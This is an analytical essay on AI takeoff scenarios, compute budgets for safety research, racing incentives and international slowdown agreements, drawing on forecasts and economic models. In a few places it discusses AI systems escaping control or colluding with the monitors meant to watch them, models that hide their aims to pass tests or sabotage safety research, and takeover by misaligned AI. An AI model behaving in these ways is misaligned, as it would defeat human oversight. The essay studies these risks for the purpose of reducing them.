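Because Plan A is so unlikely to be adopted, it lowers the overall risk much less than it would if adoption were certain. Suppose the risk is 15% with Plan A and 75% without it. With a 20% chance of adoption, the overall risk is (20% × 15%) + (80% × 75%) = 63%. With a 5% chance, it is 72%.

The deal might also not last. In a discussion below *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a member of the AI Futures Project gave about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or weaken significantly before a secret project could matter, or by 2040. They put the chance that such a project would reach expert-level AI undetected by then at about 10%, partly because it would have around a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

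If the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, and the risk is the same every year, that risk is about 6% a year. At that rate, the deal would have a 31% chance of failing within six years and a 75% chance within 22. This is the time-based risk from the earlier table, and it explains why the authors don't simply recommend waiting as long as possible.

A 50% chance that the deal fails is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15% risk under Plan A unless most failed deals end reasonably well. Even if every catastrophe followed a failed deal, at most 30% of failed deals could end in catastrophe, far below the 75% for a race. The risk might be lower after a collapse because researchers would have had extra years to work on alignment, governments might have destroyed the new data centres, and a deal could be "degraded" without anyone returning to a full race. Anyone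 who finds those reasons weak should put the risk under Plan A well above 15%.

### Is the slowdown too slow, or not slow enough?

Alexander worries most that developers would go too slowly. He points out that the New START nuclear treaty between the US and Russia ran into trouble in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until a university's computers were enough and inspectors could not find every project. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help reduce. He concludes that the plan has to achieve its aims within a decade or two.

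Others think Plan A doesn't slow AI development enough. On the forum where the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one commenter argued that limits on large data centres won't save anyone if researchers remain free to publish. The commenter thought somebody would probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that under Plan A the discovery would be public. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, much as the US restricts knowledge about nuclear weapons.

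One reply was that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that a large majority of past algorithmic gains have needed large amounts of compute to work. The team also said that restrictions on speech would make it harder for outsiders to assess the risks, but was open to a stricter version if governments supported one. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had an extremely efficient algorithm, and argued that the deal might fail anyway because each could run superintelligent AI without the other's knowledge. The original commenter agreed that this would be very bad but still preferred it, because any delay gives people more time to find a way out.

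A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, suggested the opposite approach of letting algorithms improve but restricting the supply of chips. This might gain 15 to 30 years in many futures, and it would leave less spare compute if the deal collapsed. The team considers this one of about five plans that could compete with its own. But by Kokotajlo's reasoning, it would also allow more of the qualitative changes he considers most dangerous.

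The most drastic alternative is to stop all frontier development indefinitely, which the scenario calls Plan S. The team behind the scenario is sympathetic and thinks Plan S might even be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, and alignment researchers would have learned less by then without more capable systems to study. One critic replied that people could use the time to develop ways to make humans more intelligent. The team answered that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster, and that greatly raising the whole world's intelligence would be almost impossible within about 30 years. The choice therefore depends mostly on how long an agreement would last and how much alignment research needs advanced AI.

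A fourth commenter doubted that people could stay in control even during the pause, arguing that millions of AI systems as capable as the best human scientists would escape any political order, however closely inspectors watched them. The plan's defenders answer that the systems would have to get past several independently trained AI monitors at once. That helps only if the monitors don't all share the same flaw and don't cooperate with the systems they watch.

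### Could governments agree to it?

Semafor's *View* compares the scenario to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that his team aimed for careful analysis, and that he hoped people with more political skill would make it persuasive. He added in an interview for Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

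Mowshowitz collects more specific objections, including that China might refuse any deal that keeps the US ahead, while the US might refuse any deal that doesn't. He agrees that terms acceptable to both would be difficult to find, but says many treaties looked impossible until circumstances changed. He compares such a change to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments took only weeks to adopt policies that almost nobody would have predicted in January 2020. The comparison shows that politics can change quickly, but the lockdowns didn't depend on rivals inspecting one another.

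Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the team consulted, says that because the scenario is an optimistic forecast, readers can't easily tell which parts its authors want and which they included for realism. He would prefer a much slower transfer of power to AI than the one the scenario describes in 2040. Mowshowitz says the authors would too, and Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that separates their hopes from their predictions. In *Plan A*'s suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) also asks people to write out rival plans in the same detail, since nobody can compare Plan A properly with proposals that exist only as general principles.

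The scenario's economics have drawn the harshest criticism. In it, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Pethokoukis (2026) argues in *Superintelligence soon* that if one key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the rest as absurd too. That goes too far, because the case for a slow takeoff doesn't depend on the growth figure. Mowshowitz accepts that the growth forecast may be too optimistic but doesn't think slower growth would change the scenario's recommendations much.

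Slow economic growth would matter more if it were a sign of a slow takeoff. Ngo suspects something like this. He notes that AI's test scores have improved far faster than its effects on the world, and he doesn't expect research to accelerate as sharply as the scenario assumes. If he is right, the world may get much of the extra time without an agreement, leaving less risk for Plan A to remove.

### How likely is a sudden acceleration?

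In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on this question. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast, and what would follow if it did.

The researchers defined "three times as fast" using effective compute, which combines larger computers and better methods in one number. It measures how much compute developers would have needed to match a newer model with their older methods. If a new model uses twice the compute, and better methods have also halved the compute needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

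| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Median chance of each of four extreme events | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. Assuming a high score on a test of day-long tasks had little effect on either group's forecasts, since many participants already expected AI to do that well by 2027. The groups disagreed more about a third condition, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. The experts thought that would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

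The groups disagreed most about the consequences. The four extreme events included a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. These events are proxies for enormous disruption and don't measure whether safeguards fail; a doubling of energy use could even be good. When participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the relative gap between them stayed as wide as before. For example, tripling estimates of 0.5% and 18% gives 1.5% and 54%.

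Participants' written reasons partly explain this. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes. They were similarly optimistic about people's ability to recover when they considered Carlsmith's premises.

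A slowdown that halved the risk would remove nine percentage points from the experts' 18% estimate, but only a quarter of a point from the other group's 0.5%. Better evidence about the speed of AI research would do little to settle this disagreement, because the two groups would still expect very different outcomes even if they agreed on the speed.

With only 18 participants, a few different answers could shift these medians, and on several questions the answers differed by factors of thousands or more. METR warns that the experts aren't representative of AI specialists. The forecasts are also old for this field. In 2026, more than a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. That estimate covers one company and doesn't use the survey's measure, but it makes the experts' 20% look more reasonable than the superforecasters' 8%.

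## How much compute will developers give up for safety, and would it be enough?

A slower takeoff makes AI safer only if developers spend the extra time on safety, and safety work needs chips that could otherwise train a better model or serve paying customers. In the LessWrong wiki's summary, Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with this overhead. Companies and governments can become more willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it, either by working more on the kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making the other kinds easier to align.

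### When is the overhead small enough?

Call the overhead that safeguards need N, and the overhead that developers will accept W, both as a share of a developer's compute. Safeguards are adequate only if N is no more than W. A forecaster who is unsure about both can work through the possible values of W:

P(inadequate) = sum over w of P(W = w) × P(N > w given W = w)

In an example with invented numbers, developers are equally likely to accept a compute overhead of 5% or 25%. There is a 40% chance that safeguards need an overhead of 3%, a 35% chance that they need 10% and a 25% chance that they need 60%. If the overhead needed is unrelated to the overhead accepted, developers who accept 5% have a 60% chance of falling short, and those who accept 25% have a 25% chance. The overall chance that safeguards are inadequate is then (50% × 60%) + (50% × 25%) = 42.5%.

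Christiano's two approaches are equally effective here. Halving every value of N reduces the chance of failure to 25%, and so does doubling both values of W, because only the ratio of N to W matters. Lowering N may be easier, since one research team can publish a method that uses less compute and every company can adopt it, whereas raising W requires persuading each company to give up more compute.

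N and W are probably related, though. If a company caught one of its models sabotaging safety research, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, so forecasters should raise their estimates of N. It would also frighten people into spending more on safety, which would raise W. The next table splits the first example into two equally likely futures, one with such an incident and one without, whose averages match the original numbers.

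| | No alarming incident | Alarming incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that developers accept 25% (otherwise 5%) | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that safeguards need 3% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards need 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that safeguards need 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that safeguards are inadequate | 34% | 48% |

The overall chance of failure is now 41%, about the same as before. But failure is more likely after the incident, even though developers are spending far more on safety. A forecaster who considered only the extra spending would put the risk after the incident at 16%, while one who considered only the harder problem would put it at 72%. A jump in safety budgets could therefore be a sign that failure has become more likely, depending on what caused the jump.

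### What have developers actually spent?

The best-known promise came from OpenAI in 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, as the economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The words "to date" matter because AI companies' compute grows quickly. If a company's compute triples, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the new total. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

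OpenAI didn't keep the promise under either reading, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that its total budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, when both its leaders resigned. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received only around 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That figure leaves out other people working on safety at OpenAI, but a forecaster who took the pledge as an estimate of W would still have been too high by a factor of ten or more.

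Anthropic has published more recent figures. In September 2026, it released a snapshot of how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, as reported by Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls this a conservative count, because it classed work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. (Some reports also give a figure of 12%, but they disagree about what it measures.)

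The 6% is a share of research compute only. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers and another 7% on free users, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. Safety's share of total compute would therefore be about 4% (6% of 66%). This estimate is rough because it combines one week of computing with six months of spending and treats internal use as research.

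Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't disclose safety spending, so investors can't get a better figure from it. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the prospectus calls the returns on that spending unclear and warns that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down, which suggests that the share it now gives to safety partly reflects pressure from rivals and isn't the most it would accept.

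### Has anyone forecast how much they will spend?

There seems to be no published survey or forecasting tournament on what share of compute developers will devote to safety. The closest substitute is a forecast by Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind work on safeguards. He estimated when most top researchers working on AGI would understand the main safety concerns and agree that at least one of them had to be solved before anyone built a superintelligent AGI. The research organisation Ought ran a competition around his forecast in 2020. Shah chose this question because companies won't pay for a safer technique unless their decision-makers think it is necessary, and those decision-makers listen to senior researchers.

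Shah began with about a 35% chance that this would happen within 20 years, 30% that it would happen later but before 2100, and 35% that it would happen after 2100 or never. After reading other people's arguments, he raised the last figure to 40%. He also raised the chance that most of these researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%.

Shah expected agreement to follow a "warning shot", an incident that made the danger obvious, after a delay of one to ten years while opinion shifted. In a fast takeoff lasting 18 months, a warning shot halfway through would leave developers nine months to change their budgets, so W might rise too late to matter. But researchers' opinions may already have moved further than Shah expected. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development,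 though signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than giving up a quarter of a company's chips.

### What would the proposed minimums change?

The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government set minimum shares of compute for certain uses instead of relying on what companies are willing to give up. In its main example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. The table compares these minimums with Anthropic's estimated shares.

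| | Customers | Safety research | Everything else, mostly capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | at most 34% | about 4% | at least 62% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 25% | 5% |

Safety's share of research compute would rise from about 6% to more than 80%. That is well above what Yoshua Bengio and others called for in 2024, which was at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use. At Anthropic, a third of research compute would be about 22% of its total compute, close to the 25% minimum, but the company could keep the other two-thirds for capability research.

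A regulator would struggle to enforce a minimum for safety compute directly, because most research helps with both safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about its research than any inspector. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that secretly used its safety compute for capability research would then be using its own compute to produce benefits it had to share with all its competitors. But if companies have to publish too much, they will keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking them, so the results may not apply to the systems that matter.

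The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. Auditors could approve redactions case by case, and the government would raise the minimum to about 25% once the rules were producing safety research without much capability progress. The group also recommends trying a minimum of 5–20% immediately. Anthropic's 4% is already near the bottom of that range, so a 5% minimum would test the publication rules but barely increase safety work. The group also takes seriously the alternative of letting companies keep the research private, with auditors checking its purpose and estimating how much it would improve the company's own models.

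### Gan's model of how much safety research is needed

These figures don't show whether 25% would be enough. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates what a company would have to spend to keep its monthly risk below a limit without falling too far behind a rival. He uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk of catastrophe, and allows each advance to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

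At full speed, the company in his model gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model:

hazard rate = (hazard rate with no safety knowledge) × e^(−S)

Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard. Because the hazard rises steeply with capability, three-quarters of the danger from full-speed development falls in the last three months.

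Gan sets the limit at a hazard rate of 0.049 a month for all three leading companies together, or about 0.016 each. With no safety knowledge at all, the most capable model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month just from operating. At that rate, a catastrophe would take about 11 days to happen, on average. The rate is 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet it.

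How long each halving takes depends on the share of compute that goes to safety. Gan assumes that with no dedicated compute, the company would still learn half as much as it does at its usual 5% share, for instance by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so a 20-fold increase in the share makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. The next table applies his formula to four shares.

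| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning, compared with a 5% share | Months per halving | Months for 5.8 halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 | 47 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 29 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.9 | 23 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 17.2 |

The company has 18 months at full speed plus the 12-month delay, or 30 months in total. Even if it used all its compute for safety, it would need 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months wouldn't be enough under any policy. Both figures are minimums, because a company that devotes all its compute to safety can't develop the more capable model.

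Gan then describes a policy that does develop it. For the first year, the company stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. Then it follows its original development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that would have taken half its compute now takes an eighth, leaving seven-eighths for safety. This policy stays below the limit if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. At the productivity he assumes, the risk is 2%.

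Customers get nothing for the whole 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years' services, though customers lose all of the value of the first two years. The five-year figure is low because compute would double ten times over that period, so most of the value comes near the end.

A regulator that was sure safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes could choose a policy that sacrifices fewer services. The company would stop capability research for only 7.5 months, then give 40% of its compute to safety, 21% to capability research and 39% to customers. This would reduce services by 4% over five years and by about half over two years, and leave a risk of 8%.

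Under this limit, N in the overhead condition is very high. Even the less compute-intensive version requires all of the company's compute for more than seven months and 40% afterwards, about ten times Anthropic's current share. N would be lower for a government that tolerated more risk, so anyone estimating N should state how much risk they count as acceptable.

### How far to trust the 8%

The inputs are judgments, as Gan says. The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the one-year lead come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the 50/5/45 split and the square-root formula as illustrations, although the 5% turned out to be close to Anthropic's estimated share.

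The most important input is the productivity of safety research, which Gan derives from the same group's example in which regulation reduces the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, each month of research at the usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. His model therefore assumes that safety research works about as well as one group's example implies, so it can't show that the research works.

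That calculation may also overstate the effect of research, because the AI Futures Project expected part of the improvement to come from other measures. If those measures account for half the improvement, research contributes much less than 8.3% a month.

Gan's results depend less on the 75% full-speed risk. He reran the model with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and lowered the monthly limit in proportion, so the minimum productivity stayed the same each time.

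In Gan's model, the company's compute keeps doubling even while it has no customers, which would be hard to fund. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. A company in that position couldn't go 30 months without income unless investors or a government paid for the chips. If its compute grew more slowly as a result, capability research would take more than an eighth of the total, and the second half of Gan's policy would work less well. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules and that the danger ends when takeoff ends.

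### Would 25% be enough?

Gan also tests fixed shares close to the AI Futures Project's minimums, with 25% of compute for safety, 7.7% for capability research and the rest for customers. He chose 7.7% because it delays the end of takeoff by exactly a year. If capability research got only the 5% that those minimums would leave, his formula gives a delay of about 15 months, longer than the estimated US lead.

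The table shows the risk that remains under different assumptions about safety research. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

| Assumption about safety research | Risk with the fixed shares |
|---|---|
| It benefits from growth in total compute as well as from a larger share | 4% |
| As productive as in Gan's main scenario | 16% |
| Half of the knowledge stops being useful as AI becomes more capable | 28% |
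| Half as productive | 40% |
| A quarter as productive | 60% |
| It achieves nothing | 80% |

So a 25% share might solve most of the problem or hardly help, depending on a number that nobody has measured. In the last row, the minimums do harm, because if research achieves nothing, a slower takeoff only keeps dangerous models in operation for longer.

A limit on monthly risk makes the length of the delay uncertain instead of the risk. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the limit is delayed by 12 months if research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. No American lead would last that long. A regulator choosing between the two kinds of rule has to decide whether it would rather leave the risk or the delay uncertain.

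The loss of knowledge in the third row is a serious possibility. Gan's policy of a year's research before any further progress works only if methods developed on today's models still protect much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of takeoff, research would have to be slightly more productive than he assumes just to stay under the limit. A new AI design could make even more of it useless. If stronger models also made safety research three times as productive, it would be better to wait about nine months before starting a year-long pause, but only by about three percentage points compared with pausing immediately.

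### Who should pay for it?

Developers who want more compute for safety have to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options in the companion paper that records OpenAI's pledge. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any advances, but customers have less compute in the meantime. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which gives safety research more time but keeps each model in operation for longer.

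In Gan's main scenario, taking compute only from customers reduces the risk from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, which Gan equates to about two months' worth. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss to customers. He recommends devoting the most compute to safety at the beginning, because early knowledge protects every later model and customers lose less while models are weaker.

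This option is far less disruptive than 30 months without customers, and it doesn't use up any of the lead over China, so companies might accept it more readily than a pause. But it leaves a risk of about one in two, which would be adequate only by a very low standard.

Whether developers should take compute for safety from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips after takeoff. If all the chips can switch to serving customers immediately, each month of delay is expensive, and it is cheaper to take compute from customers now. If they can't, delay costs less, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. Capability research also becomes the cheaper source when it uses more than 64% of compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan notes that, according to its accounts, one leading company spends at least 73% of its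 compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, which would make capability research the cheaper source. But if this company is Anthropic, as the figures suggest, up to seven points of the 73% could be free users and about four more are safety research, which could leave capability research below 64%.

### How productive is safety research?

Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. Gan thinks this is grounds for optimism but doesn't give regulators a number they can use.

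AI systems should speed up safety work most on problems with a clear score to improve, because they can try many methods and keep whichever scores best. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a company can turn extra compute directly into more research, which would make the most optimistic row in the table of fixed shares more plausible.

Developers may not be able to measure the faults that would matter most in a takeoff. A model that hides its aims, for example, could pass every test its developers had thought of. Nobody knows whether a method that works on a small model will work on a far more capable one. An 8.3% fall in a measured fault also doesn't imply an 8.3% fall in the chance of a catastrophe.

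Some safety research also speeds up capability research, which reduces its value. In Gan's main scenario, a well-timed one-year pause in capability research that moves the freed compute to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 55 percentage points. The reduction is 49 points if a fifth of the compute used for safety also advances capability.

Somebody also has to decide which research is worth doing. Even experts could easily choose badly, since nobody has yet seen which proposals reduce the risk.

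If AI is worse at choosing safety research than at doing it, people will have to select the projects, and their time doesn't double every six months as the compute does in Gan's model. Some of the compute could then go to useless work. By Gan's formula, a company that gave 25% of its compute to safety but wasted half of it would take about 6.2 months to halve the hazard instead of 5.0. The delay is modest because the formula has steep diminishing returns. Choosing the wrong problems throughout would be much worse, because it would make all the research less productive, including the part that needs no extra compute.

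## How much does competition change the odds?

A company with close rivals risks losing its lead whenever it spends time or compute on safety. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind *AI 2040*, estimates how much difference this makes. He describes five futures that differ mainly in political will, meaning how much companies and governments are prepared to give up to prevent an AI takeover. He puts the chance of a takeover at 7% in the future with the most political will and 75% in the one with the least.

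### Greenblatt's five plans

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Lead time available for safety | What that allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handover to AI systems |
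| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | A little compute for reducing risk, getting safety research out of AI systems and preparing for a handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Hardly any safety work, so the priority is to build political will |

The handover in Plans C and D is the point where people let AI systems run AI development, including the work of making the next systems safe. A company with only a few months to spare can't finish that work itself, so it tries to make its AI trustworthy enough to continue it.

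Greenblatt's tentative estimate for Plan D is about 45%. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place.

Plan D's ten people, with little compute and almost no lead time, seem to lower the risk by a surprisingly large 30 percentage points compared with Plan E. The total hazard (H in the slowdown example) is 1.39 for Plan E, 0.60 for Plan D and 0.07 for Plan A, so a small team removes more than half of the hazard. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris similarly thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems especially hard, would probably deal with most of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have time for or are willing to take.

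Some of the 30 points probably reflect the kind of company involved. A company that won't support even ten safety staff is likely to be careless in other ways, so giving it a small safety team might not bring its risk down to 45%.

Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, and his estimates suggest why. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan D would lower the overall risk of takeover by 3 points, and moving them from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 3.8 points. The benefits are similar, but a few company leaders could bring about the first change, while the second needs a treaty. He has since become less optimistic about Plan A, and his estimate for *AI 2040* was about 19%. With that figure, the second change would lower the risk by only 2.6 points.

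Lifland expects less from a modest safety effort than Greenblatt does. He put the risk at 60% if the leading company uses part of its lead for safety, which resembles Plan C. Greenblatt puts it at 45% for Plan D, where the company does less than that. Both give 75% for the worst case, so they seem to agree about how dangerous an all-out race is and disagree about how much a company could achieve with a few months' lead and some willingness to use it for safety.

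### A careful company with a small lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen examine Plan C more closely in their alignment roadmap, a self-described rough draft that accompanies *AI 2040*. They assume that a responsible company leads, its leaders will accept major sacrifices such as slowing down for several months, and its competitors will overtake it within one to twelve months if it stops. The same plan could apply to a US government that regulates its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, and that won't sabotage Chinese projects.

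Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. They also expect companies to behave much less sensibly than the plan recommends. "Most likely" could mean less than 50% if there are several other possible outcomes. But it is still more pessimistic than Greenblatt's 2025 figures imply, since he put the chance of takeover at only 45% in a future with less effort.

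The pessimism partly reflects their assumption that the responsible company still leans towards continuing and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning.

### Why would companies race if they would all prefer not to?

Suppose three companies each expect to be worth $1 trillion if no catastrophe happens. Any of them can speed up by a month to improve its chance of dominating the market. The better chance is worth $20 billion, all of it at the other two companies' expense. Speeding up also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three, which costs each of them $10 billion on average.

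A company that speeds up is $10 billion better off than if it hadn't, whatever the others do. But if all three speed up, their chances of winning are unchanged, the risk of catastrophe rises by three percentage points, and each company is $30 billion worse off than if none had. The companies' calculation leaves out the harm to the public, which would suffer most in a catastrophe.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds this dilemma to the takeoff model Gan used to study safety compute. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. The earlier a company finishes takeoff, the better its chance of winning a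 commercial prize.

| | Companies race | Companies follow a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

The common rule is the single research share that would maximise the three companies' combined payoff, so they are going much too fast even in purely commercial terms.

To find out why, Gan looks at the effect of one more month of delay. At racing speed, it would cut the total hazard by about 0.083, lowering the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. He also assumes that a payoff loses 0.25% of its value for every month it is late. A company that bore all of the danger it created, and had no prize to compete for, would therefore accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by more than 0.0025. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger, which triples that threshold to 0.0075, still less than a tenth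 of 0.083. Impatience and shared danger therefore can't explain why the companies keep racing, and Gan attributes the rest to the prize.

That conclusion depends on how Gan set up the model. He assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into capability research, then sets the prize's influence at whatever level makes them choose that share. He doesn't measure how much an early finish improves a company's chance of winning.

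The order in which he removes the two causes also matters. If he removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1% closes. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and shared danger for 35%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If that risk is below about 12%, or a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no prize of influence, however large, would make companies settle on a 50% share.

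The 4.1% risk estimate is probably too optimistic. Under Gan's formula, a 69-month takeoff means spending only about 0.06% of compute on capability research. The formula assumes that safety researchers keep learning at the same rate throughout, so by the end their knowledge has cut the hazard by a factor of about 380, compared with about five in an 18-month race. If research became less productive after the first few years, the risk would be higher. Lifland estimated 28% for a takeoff of almost the same length agreed between the US and China.

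### Which rules would slow a race?

A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows every company. In Gan's model, its rivals only partly match the slowdown, and they might not slow down at all if the prize were of a different kind.

Adding companies makes the problem worse, even if the total hazard at a given speed stays the same. Each company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates, so it needs a bigger safety benefit before it will accept a delay. If each new company also adds its own hazard, companies may put a smaller share of compute into capability research, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

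Requiring every company to devote compute to safety doesn't remove the reason to race. With a 25% requirement, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6% if companies could still choose their own speed. In Gan's earlier work, the risk was 16% with the same requirement when the rules also limited capability research to 7.7% of compute.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, committing to four layers of safety controls and audits. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody can enforce it in court. Gan notes that it sets no limit on the speed of development, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could still make development safer at any given speed.

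Publishing research would work better, at least in theory. If every company released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would bring all of them closer to the dangerous systems. Gan's companies then slow down to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some results back, and what they did publish would help foreign competitors. The agreement in *AI 2040*, which includes China, requires companies to publish their AI research and has inspectors audit their data centres, so holding results back would be harder and foreign competitors would have to publish too.

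### Why agreements between countries weaken over time

A government can impose a common rule on its own companies but not on another country's. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months ahead. In the model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, rather than six, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries. The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would take longer to catch up with a stopped leader than the current gap.

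During the pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. Either could secretly train a stronger model, so they pay for monitoring to detect cheating in time to respond. The less time they have, the more monitoring they need. The agreement can last only while the necessary monitoring costs no more than each country gains from cooperating.

Chips keep accumulating during the pause, which gradually undermines it. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. After two years, it could do the same research in 5.74 months because it would have more compute, even though neither country's models had improved. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.89 months, which it no longer has after month 18.9.

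| Assumption | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also commit to matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

The leader has less time when its rival is more equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

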